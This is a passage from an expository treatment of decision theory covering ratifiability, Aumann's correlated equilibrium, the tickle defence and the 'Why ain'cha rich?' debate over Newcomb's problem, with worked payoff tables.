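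The shortcut can mislead when the gap in one column is much smaller than the gap in the other. Suppose Up pays 11 if the predictor predicted Up and 0 if it predicted Down, while Down pays 10 and 1,000. Up has the highest payoff in the column where it is correctly predicted, 11 against 10. But after the player chooses Up against a 99% accurate predictor, Up's expected payoff is 10.89 and Down's is 19.9, so Up fails. It passes only if the accuracy is at least 1,000/1,001, about 99.9%.

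Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that if the predictor is accurate enough, an evidential decision theorist only has to compare a with d. Someone who reasons by dominance compares whole rows, a with c and b with d. An option that dominates every other option always passes the ex post test. An option that does worse than the same rival in every column always fails, because it also does worse than that rival in any average of the columns.

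With only two options, and ignoring ties, the shortcut singles out one option only when that option dominates the other. If Up passes the test by the shortcut and Down fails, then a is higher than c and b is higher than d, so Up dominates. In the earlier example with payoffs of 120, 90, 130 and 70, neither option dominates and neither passes. In other tables, both pass. With three or more options, one option can be the only one to pass without dominating the others.

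### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey set out what became evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Newcomb's problem convinced him that the theory sometimes recommends the wrong choice, and in the second edition (1983) he proposed that an agent should make only "ratifiable" decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the agent would still rate the chosen act at least as highly as any other, supposing she had finally decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes a shorter version from Jeffrey: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

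Ellery Eells had discussed related ideas in 1982. Harper and Skyrms then stated the idea as the inequality above, and the economist Hyun Song Shin studied what it means in games, where it involves claims about what would happen if a player acted differently.

Jeffrey hoped to get the causal theorist's answer in Newcomb's problem without using causal notions. Skyrms argues that the inequality can't do this. Savage's framework has no probabilities of states given acts, so nobody can state the test in it. Jeffrey's framework has those probabilities, but it treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and the test only makes sense once someone has identified the states as the things that acts don't influence.

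The result depends on which columns the table uses. Nozick's second table for Newcomb's problem has the columns "correct prediction" and "incorrect prediction". The agent is 99% confident that the prediction is correct whichever option she chooses, so taking one box would score higher in both tests. It would therefore pass, and taking both boxes would fail. She can rule out this table only by making a causal judgment about what her choice affects.

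### Aumann's correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann arrived at the same condition without knowing the philosophers' work. He was looking for a reason why rational players should end up in an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best if the others play theirs, but the definition doesn't explain why she should expect them to. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) gave an explanation that uses a more general kind of equilibrium.

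In a correlated equilibrium, a chance device picks a move for each player and tells each one only her own, and no player expects to gain by disobeying when the others obey. For example, if Ann and Bob want to meet at a party, a coin flip could send both to party A on heads and both to party B on tails. Each has a reason to obey, because each can infer where the other will go.

The link to the ex post test takes one step of algebra. Let a be the move the device suggests to Ann and S the moves it suggests to everyone else. The test says that, for every b,

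Σ P(S | a) × [u(a, S) − u(b, S)] ≥ 0

P(S | a) is P(a and S) divided by P(a). Multiplying both sides by P(a) gives

Σ P(a and S) × [u(a, S) − u(b, S)] ≥ 0

This is Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium, which has to hold for every player, every move a and every alternative b. The two inequalities are equivalent whenever P(a) is above zero. If P(a) is zero, every term in the second sum is zero, so a meets the condition trivially, but P(S | a) is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The ex post test needs only P(S | a), while the multiplied version also needs a probability for the player's own move, which Spohn and Levi thought she could not have while deliberating.

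Aumann's best-known example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare:

| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The device picks each of the first three cells with probability 1/3 and never tells both players to dare. If it tells Ann to yield, she knows it is equally likely to have told Bob to yield or to dare.

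- Yield: ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4
- Dare: ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5

If it tells her to dare, she knows it has told Bob to yield, so daring gives her 7 and yielding gives her 6. She does best to obey in both cases, and so does Bob.

Before she gets a signal from the device, she thinks Bob is two-thirds likely to yield, which gives yielding and daring the same expected utility of 4⅔, so her prior probabilities would not have settled which to choose. With the device, each player has an expected payoff of 5, for a total of 10, which is more than the totals of 9, 9 and 9⅓ in the game's three Nash equilibria.

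Aumann's theorem concerns players who have no such device. Each player learns something about the world, which may include clues about the other players, and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility given what she has learned. If the players also have the same prior probabilities, the resulting pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium.

Skyrms explains the role of ratifiability in the proof. Suppose a woman will hear one of several weather forecasts and then do what is best. If carrying her umbrella is best after a forecast of showers and best after a forecast of storms, then it is best given that she has heard one or the other. If those are the only forecasts after which she would carry it, then she carries it exactly when she has heard one or the other, so carrying it is best given that she carries it. Anyone who knows that she will choose this way, and how she would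 settle ties, can therefore be sure in advance that her choice will pass the ex post test.

In Newcomb's problem, such an agent would have to be certain from the start that she will take both boxes. Her probabilities given that she takes one box would then be undefined, so she could not calculate the evidential expected utility of doing so.

A gap remains between these results and Newcomb's problem. Aumann considered the objection that a player's own choice can't help her guess what others will do. He replied that she conditions on the information that leads her to choose, such as being told to yield, rather than on the choice itself. The agent in Newcomb's problem gets no message, and her choice itself is her evidence about the box. Skyrms narrows the gap by allowing that the "experiment" from which someone learns might consist of just sitting and thinking. If thinking about the boxes shows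 the agent what sort of person she is, and the predictor had already noticed this, she is in much the same position as a player who has received a signal. If it shows her nothing before she decides, Aumann's inequality still holds for her, but his explanation of it doesn't apply.

### Do the players need the same prior?

The assumption that all players start from the same prior probabilities is controversial, as Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, notes. Aumann defended it on the ground that rational people with exactly the same information have no reason to disagree, and he showed what can happen without it. In one of his games, whatever one player gains the other loses. The payoffs to the row player, Ann, are:

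| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Classical game theory recommends top and left. But suppose Ann, having chosen middle, thinks Bob is two-thirds likely to have chosen centre and one-third likely to have chosen right. Her expected payoff is then 3 from middle, 2 from top and −3 from bottom, so middle passes the test. Bob can have the opposite opinion about how their choices are related, so that his choice also passes and he too expects to gain 3, although they can't both be right about the odds.

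Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, defend Aumann's conclusion with a different argument. They require the players to be jointly coherent, which means roughly that an outsider can't combine bets the players would accept into a sure profit at their expense. From this requirement they derive a weakened form of the common prior instead of assuming it as an axiom.

Someone who applies the ex post test to her own choice needs only her own probabilities, so the dispute doesn't affect her calculation in Newcomb's problem. But the dispute does show that the test puts few constraints on those probabilities. If an agent wrongly believes that her choices are strong evidence about the state, she can pass the test with a choice that nobody else would think sensible.

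### Frahm's objection to Aumann

In Aumann's model, a full description of the world includes what every player does. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, takes this to imply that the players know each other's strategies, meaning that each knows what the others do in every state. He argues that such players would not choose independently. If Ann knows Bob's strategy, and would still know it if he changed it, she can adapt hers to it, and Bob can do the same. Then it is a mistake to hold Bob's strategy fixed when calculating Ann's gain from changing hers.

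Frahm illustrates this with two prisoners sitting with the lawyer who will announce their testimonies in court. Each hears what the other proposes to say and can still revise her own answer. If one proposes to confess, the other will switch to confessing too, so neither can betray the other. Both therefore deny the crime, and each gets one year instead of four. This isn't a correlated equilibrium of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since each would do better to confess if the other's answer were fixed. Frahm concludes that rational players need not be in a correlated equilibrium.

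The lawyer makes this a different game, though, because each prisoner can respond to what the other does, and game theorists would write those responses into the strategies. In Aumann's model, a player can know which move goes with each state without being able to see another player change his mind. Aumann also points out that a player decides using only her own prior and information, so what she knows about the other players' priors and information doesn't affect the result. Frahm's argument is even weaker for a predictor who has already filled the box, because the predictor can't respond to anything.

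Frahm's second complaint applies more directly to the ex post test. A person who is deliberating still has her options open, while other people's choices are fixed only from a point of view where hers is fixed too. Frahm credits Levi with observing that Aumann tacitly requires each decision to be optimal ex post. Someone who uses the ex post test requires this openly, and then has to explain why a person who hasn't chosen yet should care about it.

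### Choosing one thing and doing another

When the agent tests one box, taking both boxes scores 991,000. But she can't expect to win that much by taking both, because she would then have chosen both, and her expected payoff would be 11,000. An evidential decision theorist can therefore object that the 991,000 shouldn't count against taking one box, since nobody can choose one box and then take two.

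Jeffrey replied that a person may not perform the act she has chosen, because something may intervene between the decision and the act. A prisoner who has decided to confess might have a stroke first, and one who has decided to stay silent might talk because someone has slipped her a truth drug. Changing her mind doesn't count, since Jeffrey assumes that the decision is final.

He applied this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner takes her own decision as a strong clue to what the other will do. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign:

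| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

By the evidential calculation, staying silent is worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so the prisoner should stay silent. Jeffrey thought she should confess. Suppose she has decided to stay silent and is now nearly sure that the other prisoner will too. If she then confessed by accident, and the accident was no evidence about what the other prisoner would do, she would get 0 instead of −1. Silence is therefore not ratifiable. If she has instead decided to confess, confessing gives −4 and silence gives −10, so confessing is ratifiable.

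The philosopher Bas van Fraassen found a case in which ratifiability gives the wrong answer. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out her decision would probably affect the other in the same way. If she decided to confess but accidentally stayed silent, her silence would be evidence that the other prisoner had stayed silent too. Silence would therefore be worth about −1 to her, compared with −4 for confessing, so silence is ratifiable and confessing isn't. Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, and while finishing the second edition he conceded that ratifiability does not handle every case of this kind.

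Sobel finds van Fraassen's case implausible, because it is hard to see why one prisoner would have a stroke exactly when the other did. But he agrees that its mere possibility is enough to refute Jeffrey's claim.

Harper's and Skyrms's version of the test avoids the problem because it doesn't involve accidents. The agent conditions on her choice once and uses those probabilities for every row. In van Fraassen's case, a prisoner who has chosen to confess is nearly sure that the other has confessed. Confessing scores −4 and silence scores −10, so confessing passes again.

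On this version, 991,000 is the payoff the agent should expect she would have received from taking both boxes, given what she believes after choosing one box. Game theorists often make such comparisons. When Aumann asks whether a driver told to yield would gain by daring, he changes her payoffs but keeps her information the same, even though she may never dare. This interpretation answers the objection that the number is meaningless, but it reintroduces the causal idea that Jeffrey wanted to avoid, since "would have received" assumes that the box's contents stay the same whichever option she takes. An evidential decision theorist can also agree that a one-boxer should believe she has passed up $1,000 and still think that this gives her no reason to take both boxes.

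### Three uses of the test

People who accept the test can still disagree about how to use it. Some might use it only to break ties. Suppose a predictor never errs. Up yields 10 if Up was predicted and 0 if Down was predicted, while Down yields 12 and 10 in those cases. An evidential decision theorist values both options at 10, and could choose Down because it passes the test and Up doesn't. In Newcomb's problem the options aren't tied, so she would still take one box.

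On a stronger view, passing is sufficient, so an agent may choose any option that passes. Skyrms's reason is that if she chooses a passing option and then updates on her choice, that option is by definition the best one by the probabilities she then has. Her opinion about how the states correlate with her choices might also change while she deliberates. He proves that this does no harm if the changes are gradual and the option keeps passing until she chooses.

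Sobel's popcorn problem is an argument against sufficiency. Someone in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so she has decided not to go and look. She believes that the cinema flashes "POPCORN!!!" on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is some left. She also believes that she would almost certainly go if and only if the signal influenced her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there was popcorn, in which case going would be much better than staying, so going passes the test. Staying also passes, because it is evidence that there is none. But she is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, and Sobel thinks that her only sensible course is to stay. Jeffrey's version of the test gives an even worse result, because on natural assumptions about what could make her go after deciding to stay, only going is ratifiable.

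A defender could answer that if she goes because of a philosophical argument, her going is no longer evidence of the signal. Sobel anticipates a version without the signal, in which the manager predicts who will come and stocks popcorn accordingly. The answer fails in that version because the manager could have predicted the argument too.

Harper treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. On his proposal, the agent discards the options that fail and chooses, from the rest, the one with the highest causal expected utility by her prior probabilities. In the popcorn problem, she would stay in her seat. Harper rules out the options that fail because committing to one would give her evidence that the commitment is irrational. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) presents Harper's proposal as a supplement to expected utility for cases in which taking an option changes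 its own expected utility. Jeffrey's original doctrine was stronger, since he counted all and only the ratifiable acts as worthy of choice.

Requiring a pass can be expensive. In a shell game of Skyrms's that Harper discusses, the agent picks one of three shells and keeps the money under it. A very good predictor has placed the money, and the payoffs in dollars are:

| | Prediction: shell 1 | Prediction: shell 2 | Prediction: shell 3 |
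|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shell 2 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Shell 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

By the column shortcut, only shell 1 passes, and it pays ten cents. Shells 2 and 3 both fail, though they would almost certainly pay $10 and $20. At least one of them also scores higher than shell 1 by the agent's prior probabilities, unless she was already more than 99.86% sure that the predictor had forecast shell 1.

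Harper's solution is a mixed choice, with a two-thirds chance of shell 2 and a one-third chance of shell 3. He assumes that the predictor can forecast these chances but not the random device's outcome. If the agent expects the predictor's forecasts to follow the same chances, shells 2 and 3 are each worth about $73.33 and shell 1 is worth nothing, so the mixed choice passes. That is much better than ten cents, but she needs a random device and a predictor who doesn't punish her for using one. The predictor in Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem punishes agents who randomize.

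If no option passes, Harper is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz had assumed that causal decision theorists should treat passing as necessary, and that an agent with no passing option should remain in a stable state of indecision. A state of indecision is stable if she prefers no definite option to it. But in some problems no state of indecision is stable either, and he wonders whether this is a reason to relax the requirement.

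## The evidential approach and the argument from riches

To evaluate an option, an evidential decision theorist asks how things will probably be if she takes it. In Newcomb's problem, she prefers a probable million to a probable thousand, so she takes one box.

Richard Jeffrey's original theory works this way, as does the version Arif Ahmed defends in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Neither needs causal notions. The agent needs to know how likely the million is given each choice, but not whether her choice influences the forecast or a third factor influences both. This is useful because people often have good statistics on correlations while they still disagree about the causes.

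The evidential verdict also doesn't depend on how the agent divides up the states. It is the same for both of Nozick's tables of Newcomb's problem, while the ex post test gives opposite answers for them. The second table, with the columns "correct prediction" and "incorrect prediction", swaps both the payoffs and their probabilities in the row for taking both boxes, so an agent who takes both boxes still has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000.

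Splitting a column makes no difference either. Suppose S divides into S₁ and S₂. Since P(S₁ | A) = P(S | A) × P(S₁ | A and S), and likewise for S₂, the two new columns together contribute

P(S | A) × [P(S₁ | A and S) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A and S) × u(A, S₂)]

to the score of A. The part in square brackets is what Jeffrey means by the utility of A together with S, so the total is what it was before the split. As Gallow notes in *Riches and Rationality*, any set of columns will do if exactly one of them must hold.

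A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still think the agent has failed to consider which of these facts she can affect.

### Whose probabilities for the alternative?

Evidential decision theorists object that the ex post test scores the alternative b with P(S | a), although those would not be the agent's probabilities if she took b. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the test gives taking both boxes a score of 991,000 by using the probabilities conditional on taking one box.

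The defender of the test replies that taking both boxes would change the agent's probabilities but not the contents of the box. If she has chosen one box, she is nearly sure that it contains the million, and taking the other box as well can't remove the money.

Gallow presents this disagreement as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Erica imagines making the same choice many times. With a 99% accurate predictor, she would average $990,000 and Chloe would average $11,000. Chloe thinks the comparison is unfair because the box is full far more often in Erica's long run than in hers. She proposes asking how taking one box would have done in her own long run, where it would have averaged $10,000. In Erica's long run, too, taking both boxes would have averaged $1,000 more than taking one. Chloe first proposes the ex post test for two options as a rule of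 rational choice, but she gives it up when Erica describes a game in which neither option passes.

Erica and Chloe agree about every number. Erica compares each option in the circumstances that usually accompany it, while Chloe compares both options in the same circumstances.

### Managing the news

In 1981 David Lewis accused evidential decision theorists of an irrational policy of managing the news. An agent who manages the news acts to get evidence that things are going well, even when her actions do nothing to make them go well.

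In Newcomb's problem, the evidential approach scores taking one box 979,000 higher than taking both. That difference is a gain of 980,000 minus the $1,000 the agent gives up whatever the opaque box holds. The gain comes entirely from the probability of the million, which is 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both, even though her choice is only evidence that the million is there and doesn't cause it to be there.

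In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) think that Lewis was right about evidential decision theory but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example. Philosophers disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, and some take one box for reasons other than the news their choice would give them. Functional decision theorists, for instance, ask what would happen if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output. If the predictor forecast her choice by working through the same procedure, a different output would have changed the forecast too. An agent can therefore take one box because she thinks her procedure controls the forecast.

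Their own example is about a prisoner, John. His captors have tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and release him if it landed heads. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds and sees a light in each. After tails the light is red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time, and after heads it is the other way round. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory after each decision, so he can't tell which round he is in, but he is certain he always decides the same way when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

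Imagine 1,000 prisoners like John, 500 for each side of the coin. If none of them pays, the tails group sees 900 red lights and the heads group sees 100, so 90% of red lights appear to someone who faces torture. Now suppose they all pay:

| | Red in round 1, then red again | Green in round 1, then red | Red lights in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails (torture) | 450 prisoners | 45 prisoners | 945 |
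| Heads (release) | 50 prisoners | 45 prisoners | 145 |

Of the 1,090 red lights, 945 (86.7%) appear to prisoners who face torture. Paying is therefore slightly good news for John, and an evidential decision theorist in his place who hated torture enough would pay. But the captors torture 500 of the 1,000 prisoners whether or not the prisoners pay. The payments only add red lights, which makes each one slightly weaker evidence of torture.

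The calculation depends on how someone who has lost track of the time should treat evidence. On one disputed view, John learns from the light only that he sees red at least once, and the probability of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that he never has the same experience twice. Their figure of 86.7% is for that version.

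Ahmed prefers a narrower definition of ostrich-like behaviour, such as taking a pill that makes you believe all is well. Evidential decision theorists don't recommend the pill, since taking it is no evidence that all is well, and Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him. Their case still counts against evidential decision theory, however ostrich-like behaviour is defined, because it is hard to see what John gets for his dollar. Paying fails the ex post test because, even with the probability of torture at 86.7%, John would do better to keep the dollar, since keeping it wouldn't change how the coin landed.

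### The tickle defence

Other philosophers have tried to show that an evidential decision theorist who thinks carefully enough will reach the causal verdict. Their arguments are easiest to follow in a medical example by Andy Egan, which Greene (2018) discusses in *Success-First Decision Theories*. Susan enjoys smoking and believes it is correlated with lung cancer only because a certain condition tends to cause both. Refraining wouldn't protect her, so it seems she should smoke, but smoking looks like evidence that she has the condition.

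Suppose that 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the condition, and that it makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the "tickle" that gives the defence its name. Among people with the craving, 70% have the condition, and among people without the craving, 10% do, whether or not they smoke. Once Susan notices whether she has the craving, her probability of having the condition is the same for both options, so even by the evidential formula she should smoke.

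People don't always feel a craving, so Ellery Eells proposed a kind of tickle that a rational person would always have. He assumed that whatever causes a rational agent's choice does so through her beliefs and desires. If she believes this and knows what her beliefs and desires are, her choice gives her no new evidence. In Newcomb's problem, her probability of the million would then be the same for both options, and taking both boxes would score $1,000 more. Jeffrey made a similar argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation.

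Skyrms found a problem with this by modelling the deliberation. Let g be the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given both. The evidential score of one box is higher by

1,000,000 × g − 1,000

so one box is ahead whenever g is above 0.001. In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently scores higher, and g shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice. If she starts out undecided, g is large and she moves towards one box. As she gets more certain, g falls. When it reaches 0.001 the options tie, and she stops there, almost sure that she will take one box but not quite. If she moved any further, both boxes would score higher and she would be drawn back.

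Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks that Skyrms ends the deliberation too early, because a tie in the scores is no reason to stop while the choice is still evidence about the box. In his model, g shrinks as the agent learns about her own attitudes, however certain she is about what she will do. She may lean towards one box at first, but she turns back when g eventually falls below 0.001, and she always ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

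Eells had answered Skyrms by supposing that the agent feels some urgency to decide and so avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that this adds a new preference to the theory, whereas his own model changes only what the agent learns.

Huttegger assumes that the agent can discover everything that connects her choice with the forecast by thinking about her own attitudes. He accepts that this may be false, because the predictor might know something about how she decides that she can't find out. In that case, g may stay above 0.001. He describes such an agent as lacking "integrity", because influences other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affect what she does. Lewis had a related complaint about the tickle defence. He thought it might show that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem, but that we can still ask what an agent who doesn't fully know herself should do.

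Neal's version of Newcomb's problem rules out Huttegger's assumption. Once the agent takes her choice into account, nothing else she knows about herself changes the predictor's accuracy, so g stays at 0.98 for her. An evidential decision theorist will take one box, while the ex post test still favours taking both boxes and requires no assumption about how well the agent knows herself.

Ahmed thinks few realistic problems are like Newcomb's problem. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither answer is obviously wrong. Schwarz is less sure that Newcomb's problem is so unrealistic. An agent faces it as soon as she believes that someone has predicted her choice, even if nobody has built a working predictor.

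### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential decision theorists who are happy to take one box often point to the money. Lewis called this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Ahmed and Huw Price set it out in steps, which Weatherson reports roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better.
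4. Causal decision theorists are therefore committed to the foreseeably worse option.

They conclude from this that taking one box is rational. Causal decision theorists accept the first two steps, so the dispute is about whether "does better" in the third step has the meaning the conclusion requires.

One defense of the third step is that an option does better when its expected return is higher. But Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this expected return is the evidential expected utility, so the defense assumes the theory it is meant to prove. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally.

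Wells rejects that explanation using a case that involves no prediction. An observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets far richer because of his eye color, even though he gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells thinks that if a predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers are likewise rich because of something in their brains that the predictor rewards.

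The two cases differ because Blue knows the colour of his eyes. His choice gives him no further evidence about the box, so an evidential decision theorist would tell him to take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is her best evidence about the scan. The eye-colour case shows that wealth can come from something other than good choices, but an evidential decision theorist already accepts that. She treats wealth as a sign of rationality when people with the same evidence choose differently.

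Another way to resist Wells's explanation is to deny that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, discusses Frankfurt cases, in which someone acts on her own but a device would have stopped her if she had been about to do anything else. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the device deprives her of the opportunity to act otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't consistently excuse two-boxers by saying they lacked the opportunity to get rich. The argument doesn't apply to those who reject that description of the device.

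The argument from riches also counts against evidential decision theorists when both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the contents gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and her choice is no longer evidence about what is in them, so causal and evidential decision theorists alike take both. The predictor expects this, so they usually find the second box empty. In Gallow's dialogue, Fred leaves the $1,000 and goes home with a million. Erica thinks he chose badly. When Chloe asks why his wealth doesn't count in his favour, Erica answers that he faced a different choice, because he could see a million dollars and she could see an empty box. This is a fair answer, but it means that people's wealth is only a fair test of their choices when they have the same evidence, and the four steps don't include that qualification.

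### Wells's two-stage problem

Wells reports that Lewis looked for a case in which the argument from riches would count against evidential decision theorists, but found none. Frank Arntzenius later proposed one, using a predictor who forecasts whether an agent will win or lose her bets. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, answered that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averaged the returns over the wrong set of acts.

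Wells tried again with a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000 in a box. The agent gets the box either way, and she can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever the box contains.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and he sets a light:

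| | Cheque in the box | Invoice in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: take it for free | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Prediction: pay for it | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

At the first stage, she can look at the light, which costs nothing, or pay $2,000 to decide without seeing it. At the second stage, she pays for the box or takes it for free.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and an evidential decision theorist, Eva, sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, he predicted she would, and the light could only be on if the box contains the cheque. If she takes it for free, the box has a two-thirds chance of containing the cheque.

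- Pay: 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000
- Take it for free: ⅔ × 6,000 + ⅓ × (−4,000) ≈ 2,667

If the light is off, paying gives a one-third chance of the cheque, and a box taken for free certainly contains the invoice.

- Pay: ⅓ × 3,000 + ⅔ × (−7,000) ≈ −3,667
- Take it for free: −4,000

Eva would pay for the box in both cases. But before she sees the light, her choice is no evidence about the coin, so paying for the box is worth −$2,000 and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She knows that she will pay for the box if she looks, so she prefers to pay $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. Casey, a causal decision theorist, looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that Eva makes the same choices if the predictor is only 99% reliable.

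An evidential decision theorist would also pay not to look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 if the predictor is 90% accurate. She would still end up richer than a causal decision theorist, since the predictor usually fills the box for her. In the coin-toss problem, the predictor arrives after the coin toss has determined what the box contains, so he can't favour anyone.

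One response is that Eva does worse than Casey because she can't bind herself to a plan. If she could commit to looking at the light and taking the box for free anyway, she would, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this can't explain the difference.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which his claim is true. He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal ones in each, although the evidential theorists typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which causal decision theorists have the same opportunities as evidential ones but end up worse off.

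As Weatherson explains the objection, Eva and Casey have different evidence at the first stage. Eva knows that she will pay for the box if she looks, and Casey knows that she won't. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that this means the two don't face the same problem. Weatherson thinks the objection proves too much, because Newcomb's problem has the same feature, with the one-boxer expecting a full box and the two-boxer expecting an empty one.

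Ahmed's side can distinguish the two cases. In Newcomb's problem, Erica and Chloe agree about what each option would be worth if they took it: $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. They have different expectations only because they choose differently. At Wells's first stage, Eva thinks looking at the light is worth −$2,000 and Casey thinks it is worth $1,000, so by Erica's standard for a fair comparison, Eva and Casey face different choices. This answer saves the argument from riches, but Eva still pays $2,000 to stop herself from doing something she already regards as a mistake.

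### Weatherson's coin and signal

Weatherson designed a game that avoids this objection. A fair coin lands and only the agent sees it. She announces Up or Down. The Demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed, and he gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Before the game he has also predicted her strategy, meaning what she will announce after heads and what she will announce after tails, and he is almost never wrong. Her payoffs are:

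| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she announces Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she announces Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she announces Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she announces Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, she announces Up whichever theory she follows, because Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. The Demon knows this. The theories differ only about what she should announce if the coin lands tails.

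If the Demon predicted Up after tails as well, hearing Up tells him nothing and he guesses at random. He also guesses at random if he hears Down, since he didn't expect it. Up is then worth the average of 40 and 28, and Down is worth the average of 0 and 44. If he predicted Down after tails, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails, so Up pays 40 and Down pays 44. After tails, therefore, she faces this table:

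| | Prediction: Up after tails | Prediction: Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidential decision theorist compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. The Demon can then infer from her announcements how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Gallow has defended a causal rule that, with a predictor this accurate, amounts to choosing the row with the larger sum. Since 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44, someone who follows this rule announces Up. She also announces Up after heads, so the Demon always guesses at random. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127, three times as much.

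Different evidence cannot explain the gap, because when the coin lands tails, both agents know that they would have announced Up after heads and that the Demon expected it.

Weatherson then replaces the payoff of 400 with x. As long as x is above zero, both agents still announce Up after heads, and x doesn't affect either agent's choice after tails. The evidential decision theorist still averages 42, but the follower of Gallow's rule now averages (108 + x) / 4. The two averages are equal when x is 60, and the evidential decision theorist is richer when x is lower. If x is 50, for example, the follower of Gallow's rule averages 39.5. So which agent is richer depends on a payoff that neither uses in the only decision where they differ.

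An evidential decision theorist could point out that, once the coin has landed tails, she gets 44 and her rival gets 34. She could add that if she chose her whole strategy before the coin toss, she would choose Up in both cases and get the 127 as well. Both points are correct, but neither makes the argument from riches work, which is supposed to be based on how much money a theory's followers end up with. Weatherson thinks we can learn from those amounts which theory it would have been best to adopt at the beginning. Evidential and causal decision theorists are answering a different question, because they both decide by the consequences of the option in front of them.

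### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene thinks the question about adopting a theory is the right one. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests a treatment by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. If the theorist changes the act, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If the theorist changes the agent's decision theory, the prediction changes with it, and agents whose theory tells them to take one box usually get $1 million. Greene calls theories that do well in the second experiment "success-first".

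A success-first agent takes one box even when both boxes are transparent, so she gets rich where an evidential decision theorist doesn't. She would also smoke in Susan's position, because no decision theory could have given Susan the condition or protected her from it. So a success-first agent doesn't treat every correlation between a choice and a good outcome as a reason to make that choice.

Causal decision theorists sometimes answer the argument from riches by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene replies that the predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene would not count it against causal decision theory if a demon killed everyone who believed it, just as a drug trial would show nothing about the drug if someone poisoned the patients who got it.

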